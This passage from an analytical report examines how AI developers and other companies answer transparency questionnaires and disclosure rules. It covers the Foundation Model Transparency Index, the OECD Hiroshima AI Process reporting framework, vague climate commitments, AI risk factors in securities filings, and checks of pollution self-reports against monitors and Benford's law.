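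Comparing companies' answers to the same question over time gives firmer evidence that some became less open. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power, but in 2025 it did not name a provider. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, which it had put at 1.2 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). Meta still reported the type of chip it had used, but no longer the number. Still, the 17-point fall greatly exaggerates the change across the industry.

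### Companies that reported on themselves

The seven companies that submitted their own reports in 2025 (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer) averaged 54.1 points. The six for which the researchers compiled reports (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) averaged 25.0. This 29-point gap does not by itself show that filling in the questionnaire raises a company's score.

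Self-reporting helps, because a company can release facts that no outsider could find. For 59% of the indicators on data, computing power and other resources, only companies that had submitted reports scored a point. But the companies chose whether to report, and those willing to answer 100 questions may have been more open to begin with. IBM's 95 points also account for some of the gap between companies that reported and those that didn't. The other six self-reporting companies average 47.3.

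Wan and colleagues looked for selection using six indicators that a company can satisfy only by making something public, such as its terms of use or the model's weights. The researchers could check these whether or not the company had sent a report. The self-reporting companies still scored higher, with 4.6 points out of six compared with 3.5 for the others. The same difference across all 100 indicators would account for about 18 of the 29 points. Six indicators are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that selection explains a good part of the gap.

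Anthropic also complicates the comparison between companies that sent reports and those that didn't. It sent no report but discussed its draft scores with the researchers at length, and it scored 46 points, more than four of the seven companies that did report. The 2024 round is better evidence that asking companies for information leads them to disclose more, because the researchers identified new information from the same companies instead of comparing willing companies with unwilling ones.

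A more serious form of selection affects the index as a whole. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from the university research centre behind the project, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to report, down from 74% in 2024. Ten of the 23 companies contacted, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, did not take part and received no score. One company that declined said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A company that expects a poor score can therefore hope to avoid one by declining, unless the researchers consider it important enough to investigate anyway, as they did with six companies in 2025.

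### Completed fields with little or false content

The description field in the bills of materials is the clearest case of a field filled in without meaningful content. Erfan and colleagues found that 99.99% of the bills had a description, but only 211 descriptions (0.22%) contained anything beyond placeholder text. The program that generated the bills may have inserted many of the placeholders.

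High scores can also come from copying. Many of the models with the top bill-of-materials score were compressed or redistributed versions of well-known models such as Llama and Gemma. Someone who republishes a model can copy the original documentation without testing whether the new version behaves the same way.

Companies can also fill a field with a refusal to disclose. In the 2025 transparency reports, Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google did the same for 30. For 27 indicators, Anthropic gave the standard reply that the information was "proprietary and not disclosed publicly". The index gives no points for such replies, but they would be counted as answers in a simpler tally of non-empty fields. They still have some value because they show that the company saw the question and chose not to answer it.

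Specific answers need checking as well. Almost all of IBM's disclosures followed the format of the example answers the researchers supplied. Wan and colleagues approvingly quote one of them, a list of safety scores for seven kinds of harm. The scores are labelled Granite 3.0, but the index assessed IBM on Granite 3.3. IBM may have reported on several versions, and there is no reason to suspect deceit, but readers cannot learn from these scores, however precise, how the newer model performs.

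Because IBM publishes the model's weights, an outsider could at least rerun the test. Many other answers can't be checked this way. In 2024, for example, several companies disclosed for the first time that they had used no human labour to create training data. The scorers judged whether such statements answered the question, but verifying them would have required examining the companies' payrolls and contracts with data suppliers.

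## A close reading of one AI risk questionnaire

Scores and completion rates leave out most of what respondents write. Respondents to the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, the questionnaire the OECD runs for the G7, publicly answer the same questions, so anyone can compare their answers line by line.

### The form and its rules

The G7 governments started the Hiroshima AI Process at their 2023 summit and later that year adopted a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire on how organisations carry out these actions. The first version, OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections, which cover identifying risks, managing them, publishing information about AI systems, governance and incidents, labelling AI-generated content, safety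 research, and benefits to society. One question has a yes-or-no box, and the other 38 have an empty text field.

Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI may answer the questionnaire if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Respondents so far include OpenAI, the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school.

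In its guide, *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework*, the OECD estimates that the form takes three to four hours, which is about five or six minutes per question. Respondents tick a box to confirm that their answers are truthful to the best of their knowledge. The OECD then publishes the answers in full under each respondent's name, without verifying them. The framework has no penalty for a false answer. It also forbids confidential information, which gives respondents a respectable reason to answer in general terms.

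### What the first respondents submitted

The fullest independent study is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group. It draws on the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025, interviews with people who had designed or used the framework, and 110 responses to a survey circulated through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. The survey sample is too haphazard to represent the AI industry. The analysis of the reports is stronger evidence, because anyone can repeat it.

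The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. One-third relied heavily on links to other websites, and about one-third referred back to earlier answers for some questions. Several organisations marked multiple questions "not applicable", sometimes for good reason. TELUS Digital, for example, explained that it did not deploy advanced AI systems.

Respondents also had different ideas of what they were supposed to describe. Thirteen wrote about the whole company, ten combined company policy with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. A customer comparing two suppliers' safety tests may therefore find a test of a named model from one and a general testing policy from the other.

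Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were planning or trying out. They described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores. Bogen and colleagues do not count how many answers had each fault, so readers have to rely on words such as "most" and "rarely".

Smaller developers often wrote in detail about their technical strengths and said little about governance, and some mixed substance with advertising. Among the developers of large general-purpose models, some wrote at length about their policies but were vague about how these worked in practice, while others gave short answers that pointed to documents elsewhere. Bogen and colleagues suggest that the companies under the most public scrutiny, which could have given the most detail, may have given less in the form because they preferred to direct readers to documents they controlled.

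Google, Microsoft and Amazon all answered the questionnaire, and all three donate to Brookings. One of the study's authors has since joined Amazon's cloud business. Those ties might have softened the criticism, but they give little reason to think the researchers exaggerated it.

### Three answers to one question

Question 1c asks respondents how they test whether a model is fit to move beyond the development stage. It mentions red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Three large developers, Anthropic (2025), OpenAI (2025) and Google (2025), answered it in April 2025, each in a report titled *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*.

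Anthropic answered 32 of the 39 questions only by directing readers to other pages. One answer, quoted in full, was "Please see the 'Internal and External Risk Assessments' section of our Transparency Hub", which is on the company's own website. One of the 32 questions was whether the company keeps internal records of how it deals with incidents, which it could have answered with "yes".

The website may well describe Anthropic's testing better than either of the other two reports. But Anthropic can change the page at any time, and the dated report will then point to text that did not exist when the company submitted it. Anyone who wants to hold Anthropic to its April 2025 answer needs an archived copy of the page.

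OpenAI gave the most specific answer. For GPT-4o, it reported working with over 100 outside testers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. It also named outside organisations that had tested its models, including METR and the British and American government institutes. Someone with access to OpenAI's contracts could check these statements.

The figures all describe the size of the effort, and OpenAI did not mention in this answer how many attacks succeeded or what result would have stopped the release. Its answer to question 1a comes closer to saying what would stop a release, since it explains that models rated "High" for dangerous capabilities need sufficient safeguards before deployment. The questionnaire probably added little to the public record, because GPT-4o had been on the market for almost a year and OpenAI referred readers to that model's system card for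 details.

Google's answer was about 400 words long. It said that "multi-layered red-teaming plays a critical role in our approach" and that test results help "inform launch decisions". Both statements would fit almost any large developer. Google also named two of its red teams, two hacking events and four kinds of risk that it tests for, including offensive cybersecurity and persuasion. It gave no dates, number of testers or results, and the only AI system it named was AlphaGo, its game-playing program. Two sentences about red-teaming reappear almost unchanged in its answer to question 2b, on what the company does with test results.

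All three companies would get full marks for question 1c if it were scored by counting completed fields. OpenAI's answer is clearly the most specific, and Anthropic's has no content to judge until the reader follows its reference. None of the answers gives enough information to decide whether a particular model was fit for release.

### Whether the questions were to blame

Bogen and colleagues attribute some of the vagueness to the questionnaire itself. They found that many questions were phrased as "Does your organization do X?" and did not elicit descriptions of what the organisation did. On privacy, companies tended to reply that they had policies but said little about how they removed personal details from training data. Their answers on accountability and risk were even less detailed.

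The text of the form partly supports this explanation. Of the 39 questions, 18 open with a part that could be answered "yes" or "no". Eleven of those include a request for an explanation, examples or other details, but seven do not. The question about using incident reports has only a yes-or-no box, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all replied "yes". A reader cannot tell from these replies whether a company studies every incident or has read only a single report.

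Question 1c asks respondents to "describe how" they test, yet Anthropic gave only a reference and Google gave mostly general prose. Asked how it protects privacy, OpenAI replied that it filters training data, trains its models to refuse requests for private information and runs "a series of evaluations", which it did not name. By contrast, Google gave some of its most concrete details in reply to a question that starts with "Is", which asked whether it used independent experts and, if so, how. Google said that outside groups had tested Gemini 1.5, some full-time and others for one or two days a week.

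Asking "how" evidently allows a specific answer but doesn't make one likely. None of the 39 questions asks for a test result. Evasive answers would be much easier to spot if the questionnaire asked for the model version, date and score, though only an experiment with different wordings could show how far companies would comply.

### The OECD's reading

The OECD drew more favourable conclusions from nearly the same reports. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) is its analysis of the first 20. In announcing it, the OECD (2025) said that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. A summary on the OECD's website, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, lists ten findings, including that companies combine numerical measures with expert judgement and that larger technology firms have more advanced evaluation methods.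 It concludes that transparency is becoming a norm.

These findings are a useful guide to what organisations report doing, but much weaker evidence of what they actually do, because the organisations volunteered and nobody checked their answers. The OECD also runs the framework and has an interest in its success. The less flattering findings are easier to believe, since respondents had no obvious reason to invent them. For example, the OECD found that the use of watermarks and similar markers for AI-generated content was still limited, and that companies had less contact with civil society than with universities and governments.

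The two readings differ more over what to infer from the reports than over the reports themselves. In its summary, the OECD concedes that the reports are sometimes hard to compare. Hersey (2025), in the MLex news article *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, likewise attributed the wide variation between them partly to the unstructured form.

Respondents also told the OECD that the exercise had helped clarify who was responsible for what and got technical, legal and executive staff to talk to each other. Bogen and colleagues add that it can help organisations find gaps in their policies. This is plausible, even though it comes from the participants. Preparing the answers may help an organisation learn about itself even where it does little to prevent concealment. But a company could get the same benefit by filling in the form without publishing it.

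Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participating organisations, most of them Japanese companies and four of them American. Bogen and colleagues report that these organisations had diverse reasons for taking part. In its summary, the OECD mentions signalling support for international norms, preparing for regulation and reassuring clients. An organisation can signal support just by appearing on the list of respondents, whatever it answers.

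### The dispute over ranking respondents

The Tokyo researchers proposed ranking or scoring the reports, but the organisations they interviewed objected. The OECD agrees with those organisations in its summary, arguing that ranking "could penalise honesty" and deter organisations from taking part.

The worry about honesty is reasonable if the ranking rewards good practice. Suppose one developer admits that it has no procedure for handling incidents, while another writes that it "takes every incident seriously". A judge scoring the procedures they describe will probably rank the second developer higher, even though the first gave the more informative answer. A ranking based on disclosure, like the Foundation Model Transparency Index, would reverse the order, but it could still reward harmless or invented detail.

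An admission can hurt a company even without a ranking, because customers and journalists can read the published report. A ranking would make the admission more conspicuous, but it would also give companies with good practices a reason to provide detail. Bogen and colleagues point out that these companies currently get little credit because outsiders cannot easily tell them from their competitors. The organisations that object to comparison have a stake in the outcome, and those with weaker practices may object because it would make the difference visible.

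The evidence that ranking deters participation is mixed. Companies became much less willing to report to the Foundation Model Transparency Index between 2024 and 2025, but the index published scores in both years, so scoring alone cannot explain the change. The Hiroshima framework has no scores, yet fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop it submitted a report in the first round.

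### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD (2026) launched a second version, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new form has 31 numbered questions, many with several parts. Respondents state whether they develop models, develop applications or deploy AI systems, and the form lists recommended questions for each role. Most questions now start with boxes to tick, followed by space for a description.

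| Subject | Version 1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Whether the organisation uses them, yes or no | How it uses them after deployment to find problems and correct them |
| Testing before release | A description of how it tests | Up to 17 practices to tick, then who decides on release and on what evidence |
| Severe risks | How it defines or classifies risks | Also the thresholds at which severe risks become unreasonable |
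| AI agents, which act with some autonomy | No separate question | Which controls it applies, such as human approval or logging |
| Results of safety tests | Not requested | Not requested |

The boxes make answers easier to compare, and a ticked box is a more definite claim than a paragraph about "our approach". If a company ticks "Independent third-party red teaming" and no third party has tested its models, the answer is false. But a company that hired testers for one afternoon can tick the same box as one that hired them for six months. An empty box may mean either that the company does not follow the practice or that nobody thought to tick it.

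Respondents can also infer from the list of practices what a good answer would contain. The copyright safeguards, for example, include retaining an intellectual property lawyer, but readers cannot learn from that how a company obtained its data. Another box describes AI training as a "non-consumptive use" of data, which reads more like a legal defence than a safeguard. Some respondents helped write the form. IT Brief Australia reported that Microsoft contributed through an informal task force that developed version 2.0. Readers cannot tell from the form who proposed which option.

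Several of the changes match recommendations Bogen and colleagues made in January, including separate guidance for different roles and a mix of closed and open questions. The new form only slightly addresses their concern about plans. Its question on telling users that they are dealing with AI invites respondents to mention mechanisms that are planned or in testing, but most of the other questions do not. The researchers also wanted to know whether anyone had independently audited parts of a submission, who had done so and what they found, but the new form has no question about this.

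The OECD asked organisations that wanted to be part of its next analysis to submit their reports by 1 September 2026. By 30 November its website listed 35 new reports, compared with 25 from the whole first round. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had reported again. Ten of the new reports came from France, which had none in the first round. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch, so official encouragement probably helped.

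However, in May the OECD named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use the new form, and only just over a third of them were on the list by the end of November. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank were among those missing. They may still report, because the OECD accepts submissions at any time. Participation improved from 25 to 35, but the new answers could still be as general as the old ones.

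### A survey that leads to grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, uses a questionnaire as part of a public ranking. For its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, test results, news reports and companies' answers to a 34-question survey. Sixteen questions were about whistleblowing, six about outside testing before release, three about the use of models inside the company, and nine about the company's safety practices and teams.

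Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that companies had shown little or no interest at first and that the new level of participation "shows that they care". But five companies had also taken part in the previous edition, according to the institute's announcement, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). That edition covered eight companies rather than nine, so the share that answered fell slightly.

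The five companies that answered received the five highest overall scores. They averaged 1.83 on a scale that runs up to 4.3, compared with 0.58 for the other four. Answering the survey is only one of the 37 indicators, so it can account for little of this gap. Companies with more to report were probably more willing to answer. Taking part did not guarantee a noticeably better result, since Z.ai answered and scored 0.88, while Alibaba did not answer and scored 0.87.

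Meta answered this survey, whose results feed into public grades, but does not appear on the OECD's list for either round of the unranked Hiroshima questionnaire, which suggests that ranking does not always deter respondents. Other companies may have chosen not to answer because they expected poor marks. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models for others to adapt. The institute also counts Hiroshima reporting as an indicator in its index, so respondents will still be compared even if they persuade the OECD not to rank them.

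The survey can add the most on subjects that companies rarely document in public. A form completed by Anthropic and published by the Future of Life Institute (2025) defines what counts as a whistleblowing policy and offers fixed choices, such as the board, executive management, the legal department and human resources. Employees would know whether their company ticked the correct ones, which gives the company some reason to answer accurately.

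Open answers added less information. In the evidence the Future of Life Institute (2025) compiled on incident reporting, OpenAI described formal response plans, on-call staff and thresholds for escalating a problem. The corresponding entry for Google DeepMind's reporting framework was "No information found". Readers learned that OpenAI claims to have plans, but not what the thresholds are or how often staff had used them.

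The graders also had evidence about how companies treat critics. They considered Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but found that the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that restricts criticism of the company. Answers to a questionnaire that covered only the policy would not have revealed this.

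## Measures of vague language in sustainability reports and securities filings

A careful reader can tell specific answers from boilerplate in three replies to the Hiroshima questionnaire, but cannot do the same for thousands of annual reports. To find out whether companies are becoming vaguer, or whether investors care, researchers need a rule that a computer can apply. They have developed such rules mainly for climate reporting and the risk-factor sections of American securities filings.

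### The cheap talk index

*How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives* (Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, 2024) measures the share of a company's climate commitments that is vague. The paper uses the term "cheap talk" for these vague commitments, a narrower meaning than in economic theory.

The index relies on ClimateBERT, a small language model that its developers trained on about two million paragraphs of climate-related news, research abstracts and company reports. Experts then labelled sample paragraphs to teach the model to apply the same labels. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for climate_detection* lists 1,300 training paragraphs and 400 test paragraphs for the label "climate-related".

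The model first picks out the paragraphs of an annual report that concern climate. Among these, it identifies commitments, which include both targets and actions the company has already taken, and classes each as specific or non-specific. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Calamai, Balalau and Suchanek, 2025) reproduces the definition of a specific paragraph, which must contain "clear, tangible, and firm-specific details". The index is the share of commitments that are non-specific.

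Here is an invented report in which each sentence stands for a paragraph:

| Sentence | About climate? | Commitment? | Specific? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sales rose by 4% to €2.1 billion." | No | – | – |
| "Flooding could interrupt deliveries from our suppliers as the climate warms." | Yes | No | – |
| "We will cut our factories' emissions by 30% between 2020 and 2030." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "We are committed to playing our part in the low-carbon transition." | Yes | Yes | No |
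| "We continue to work with partners to reduce our carbon footprint." | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three commitments are non-specific, so the index is 2/3, or about 0.67. The index would rise to 1 if the company deleted its 30% target, while deleting the two vague sentences instead would lower it to 0 without telling readers anything new. A company that makes no commitments has no score.

The index also doesn't measure how much a commitment matters. If the company added "In March we replaced 40 light bulbs at our head office", its score would improve to 0.5.

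### What the index found

Bingler and colleagues applied the method to 14,584 annual reports for 2010 to 2020 from 1,543 companies in the MSCI World Index, which covers larger companies in developed countries. They chose annual reports over separate sustainability reports partly because annual reports are legally binding, which gives companies a stronger reason to be accurate. Climate commitments grew by nearly 20% relative to 2010, while the average cheap talk index grew by almost 80%.

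Bingler and colleagues then compared companies involved in three climate initiatives with companies that were not. In the regressions they presented, the index was about 3.5 percentage points higher for companies that publicly supported the reporting recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). It was about 6.3 points lower for companies targeted by Climate Action 100+, a group of investors that presses large emitters to change. Companies that had announced targets verified by the Science Based Targets initiative did not differ detectably from the rest, so outside verification of a target apparently does little to improve the wording of the rest of the report.

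In their summary for investors, Bingler and colleagues wrote that supporting the TCFD "led to" more cheap talk, but their method cannot establish this. It adjusted for country and for conditions in each sector and year, but it did not isolate changes within the same company. Companies with little to report may have been drawn to an initiative they could join by declaring support. For 2017 to 2020 alone, when the TCFD's recommendations were available, the difference also shrank to about two points and could have been due to chance.

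The result for investor pressure was more robust, at 6.4 points in the later years and about four points after adjusting for companies' finances. But Climate Action 100+ chose which companies to target, and large emitters may already have been writing more precisely because regulators required them to measure their emissions.

The index had no detectable relationship with growth in emissions over the full decade, but from 2017 to 2020, companies with more cheap talk increased their total emissions faster. For emissions from a company's own operations and purchased energy, the link appeared in only one of two versions of the analysis. Total emissions also include those of suppliers and customers, which are harder to measure, and the data mixed reported figures with estimates. The regression paired each year's index with the same year's change in emissions, so it is weak evidence that vague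 promises predict a company's later behavior.

### How far to trust the labels

Calamai and colleagues ran new tests on the labelled paragraphs behind the index. They scored models out of 100 using F1, which combines the share of the right paragraphs a model finds with the share of its choices that are correct. A model of the same type as ClimateBERT scored about 82 at recognising commitments and 77.5 at recognising specific paragraphs. A much simpler method, based only on how often each word appears, scored about 72 on both. Much of what the larger model detects is therefore probably vocabulary, such as percentages and years.

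The labelling rules did not make clear whether a description of company values or an existing procedure counts as a commitment. This kind of ambiguity accounted for nine of the 20 errors that the researchers examined for that label.

Newer models have not removed the problem. *ESGPT* (2026) describes a paragraph in which a company quoted a United Nations report on what the world must do to limit warming, such as phasing out coal. All five models in the comparison, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, labelled the paragraph as concerning climate commitments and actions, although the company had promised nothing. If the index made the same mistake and classed the passage as non-specific, it would penalise the company for vague wording in the UN report.

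One wrong label can greatly change a short report's score. In the invented report, misreading one vague sentence as specific would cut the index from 0.67 to 0.33. Random errors partly cancel out when averaged over thousands of reports, so the index is better suited to comparing large groups than to accusing a particular company.

The results also depend on whether a study counts paragraphs or companies. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) applied similar labels to whole companies and found that 83.1% of those with climate commitments gave specific disclosures. Vague commitments look fairly rare by that measure. But a company can surround one precise promise with vague ones, and a count of companies may miss the vague promises that a count of paragraphs will register.

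### Measuring what a company leaves out

A report can be entirely specific and still mislead readers by covering only harmless matters. To measure this, Marquis and Toffel, in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, a study they published with Zhou in 2016, compared how many environmental indicators a company disclosed with how much those indicators mattered:

*selective disclosure = share of relevant indicators disclosed − share of environmental damage those indicators represent*

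In one example, a railway company produces 27 pollutants and publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%, but those 22 cause only 51% of its environmental damage. Its score is the first share minus the second, or 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A score near 1 means a company has disclosed many minor pollutants and hidden the major ones. A negative score means it has disclosed the most damaging ones. Companies that disclose everything and companies that disclose nothing both score 0, so readers also need a count of completed fields.

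The study covered 4,750 companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. Companies that did more environmental damage were less selective in what they disclosed, by about 0.1 for each standard deviation of damage, which is large compared with the typical spread of scores. Marquis and Toffel attribute this to scrutiny, since heavy polluters attract activists and journalists who might expose a misleading report. Neither the number of environmental groups in a country nor its civil liberties had an overall effect. But the gap between heavy and light polluters was wider where campaigners were numerous and free to speak, which supports the scrutiny explanation.

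Another explanation is that many heavy polluters do damage largely through greenhouse gases, which they often report anyway. A cement maker that discloses only its carbon emissions gets a low score without being especially candid. The researchers adjusted for industry and for membership of the Kyoto climate treaty, which should remove some, but perhaps not all, of this effect.

Companies with shares listed on a foreign exchange were also less selective, with an average predicted score of −0.106 compared with −0.051 for the others. Because both averages are below zero, the typical company by this measure disclosed slightly more of its damage than its number of completed indicators would suggest, so this kind of selective disclosure was not the norm.

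The weights came from Trucost, a research firm that estimated each company's pollution from its revenue in each industry and put a price on every tonne. An equivalent score for AI developers would need a list of relevant dangers and a weight for each. There is no accepted price for a model's ability to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A researcher could count the dangers a developer had reported on, but could not say what share of the total risk they represented.

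### Whether specific risk factors inform investors

Companies would have little reason to provide specific wording if investors ignored it. In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) tested whether investors do ignore it, using a simpler measure of specificity. They counted the names of people, places and organisations, percentages, sums of money, times and dates in a risk-factor section, then divided the total by the number of words in the section.

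One example sentence, "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply", contains two names in nine words, so it scores about 0.22. "One of our geographic segments relies heavily on one supplier" contains no names and scores 0. Accounting students also rated a sample of real risk sections, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the computer's. This is respectable agreement, but the two could still differ a lot on a particular filing.

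The main sample was 14,865 annual filings from 2006 to 2011, which averaged about five specific items per 100 words. Risk sections grew longer over these years, but the number of specific items grew more slowly. A company's share price moved more in the three days around the filing when the section was more specific. A one-standard-deviation increase in specificity was associated with an extra movement of 0.08 percentage points, compared with an average movement of 4%.

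The effect is therefore real but tiny, about one-fiftieth of the usual reaction. As a check, Hope and colleagues compared the wording of the 2006 filings with share prices from 2001 to 2004, before companies had to publish these sections. They found no relationship, which makes it less likely that companies with more specific wording simply have more volatile share prices.

A second test used 627 sets of forecasts by analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley, who had to give an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation for each company. A wide gap between the valuations should indicate a risky company. The gap helped predict how far the share price would later differ from the analyst's central forecast, but only for companies whose risk sections were specific rather than vague. The sample is small and comes from one bank, but this is more direct evidence that specific risk sections are useful than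 a brief movement in the share price.

Even generic-looking risk factor sections contain some information. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (2014) found that companies facing greater risk disclosed more risk factors, and that companies gave more space to the types of risk they actually faced.

Investors do not always reward detail. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* reports experiments in which participants were more willing to invest when the text was more specific about a risk's causes, but less willing when it was more specific about the consequences. An AI company that used this finding to attract investors would explain in detail how its model might fail and stay vague about who would be hurt.

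### AI risk in annual filings

The largest study of AI in these filings is *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025). Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 American annual filings from over 7,000 companies for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. In a random check of 385 matches, only two were unrelated to AI.

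The increase was even steeper among the large companies in the S&P 500. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of them disclosed a material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023.

These counts include any company that mentions the topic, even in a single sentence. For 2024, 26% of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business. Some had good reason. Baker Hughes, an energy technology company, warned that attackers were using AI to improve their methods, which could affect even a company that didn't use AI. Others may have copied a warning that their lawyers had seen elsewhere. Huang, Shen and Zang (2018) point out in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005* that risk factors can give companies legal protection for statements about the future, so adding one may be worthwhile even if no investor reads it.

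Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read 444 sentences from 50 filings, including those of the ten largest technology companies, and found boilerplate in every group. Meta, for example, wrote that "there can be no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products", which almost any company could say and no later event could prove wrong.

Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment fund, was more forthcoming. It wrote that AI systems often do not reveal how they reach their results, and that "neither the Sponsor nor any Portfolio Entity can fully validate this process". Here the fund admits a limit on its own abilities, and evidence of a full validation would contradict it. The statement still falls well short of the best possible answer, which would name the system, the test and the error rate.

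The method of Hope and colleagues would rank Blackstone's sentences in the wrong order. The admission contains no named organisation, number or date, so it would probably score 0, the same as Meta's sentence. Elsewhere in its filing, the fund noted that "the EU adopted the Artificial Intelligence Act in 2024". That sentence has two countable items, "EU" and "2024", in nine words, so it scores 0.22, as high as the sentence about China and Microsoft. Thousands of companies could print the same sentence without revealing anything about themselves. Counting names works for disclosures about suppliers and debts, but for AI it may mostly give high scores to companies that cite new laws.

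Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did not try to measure boilerplate systematically, and 50 filings are too few to say how common it is. None of the 50 filings mentioned dangerous capabilities of AI models or jobs lost to AI, although the sample included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Google, which Alphabet owns, told the OECD a few months later that it tested its models for offensive cybersecurity and persuasion. The disclosures probably differ because they answered different questions. Securities filings cover what could hurt shareholders, and the largest technology companies tended to describe harm to society as something that other people might do with their products.

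### Uncertainty, secrecy and false detail

Companies can object that vague language is sometimes the honest choice. Nobody knows how courts will apply a new AI law, so a precise forecast of its cost would be made up. A full description of a safety test might also help competitors. Hope and colleagues found that companies that spent more on research and development wrote less specific risk factors, which gives some support to the point about competitors. The link between specificity and share prices also appeared only among companies with no research spending.

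Neither uncertainty nor secrecy excuses every vague answer. A company can say exactly what it did and admit that it doesn't know what the result means, as Anthropic did when it reported a manipulation test and called the outcome inconclusive. Secrecy may justify leaving out the details of a test, but it hardly justifies leaving out the fact that the test took place. A regulator could find out whether a company was protecting trade secrets or had no details to give by asking for the same answer in confidence, because the answer would then stay vague only if there were no details.

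None of the measures can detect a lie told in specific terms. Hope and colleagues explicitly assume that companies can withhold details but cannot provide false ones. The index for the invented climate report would still be 0.67 if the company had no plan to cut its emissions by 30%, or had never measured them.

This weakness will matter more if investors or regulators come to rely on the scores. Bingler and colleagues cite earlier research showing that companies already adjust their wording for software that reads their reports, and Calamai and colleagues warn that companies could use the new tools to polish their messages. A company can add a date and a percentage to a promise in a few seconds. Checking whether the figures are true requires a record that the company did not write. *Measuring climate credibility?* (2026) begins to do this with an "Emissions-to-Talk Index", which relates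 what companies say about climate to what they emit.

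## Company reports compared with measured pollution and recorded AI incidents

Researchers have checked companies' pollution reports against air monitors and fuel records for about two decades. In 2026, two teams similarly compared securities filings with databases of incidents in which AI systems caused harm.

### Toxic releases and air monitors

Many American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. The EPA publishes these figures in its Toxics Release Inventory, but plants may estimate them instead of measuring. Companies also have a reason to show progress. A speaker at a workshop recorded in the EPA's *Benefits of Environmental Information Disclosure* (2011) recalled that companies' share prices fell abnormally when the first figures came out in 1989. The companies whose shares fell most then cut their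 emissions by more than others in their industry.

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) tested whether reported cuts were real by comparing the air emissions in the inventory with concentrations of the same chemicals at EPA monitors. Large drops in reported emissions did not always coincide with similar drops in the measured concentrations.

An air monitor measures pollution from all sources. If a factory halves its emissions of a chemical that comes mostly from traffic and other plants, the measured concentration may hardly change. Weather can also hide a real reduction. A mismatch between a plant's report and the monitor's readings is therefore a good reason to inspect the plant, but it doesn't prove the report was false.

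De Marchi and Hamilton's second test looked only at the first digit of each number. In many sets of figures that range from very small to very large, low first digits are much more common than high ones. Benford's law gives the expected share of numbers that start with the digit *d*:

*share = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)*

About 30.1% of the numbers should start with 1, 17.6% with 2 and only 4.6% with 9. Steady growth shows why, because a quantity that grows by 10% a year takes more than seven years to get from 100 to 200 but only about one year from 900 to 1,000. People who guess or invent numbers tend not to reproduce this pattern.

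The first digits of reported lead and nitric acid emissions did not follow Benford's law. De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not reporting accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals. But the test cannot distinguish invented numbers from those distorted by innocent causes such as rounding. It would also miss the most obvious form of cheating, uniform under-reporting. If every plant reported half of its true emissions, the first digits would still follow Benford's law, because multiplying all the numbers by the same factor preserves the pattern.

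The accuracy of the same form can also change over time. Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, also used Benford's law and found that the lead figures had become more accurate, which they called a puzzle. At the EPA workshop, the economist Linda Bui said that methods for estimating releases had changed over 16 years and that reporting staff changed often. Reported emissions might therefore fall because a new employee used a new formula, even if the factory ran as before.

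### Reported reductions and actual emissions

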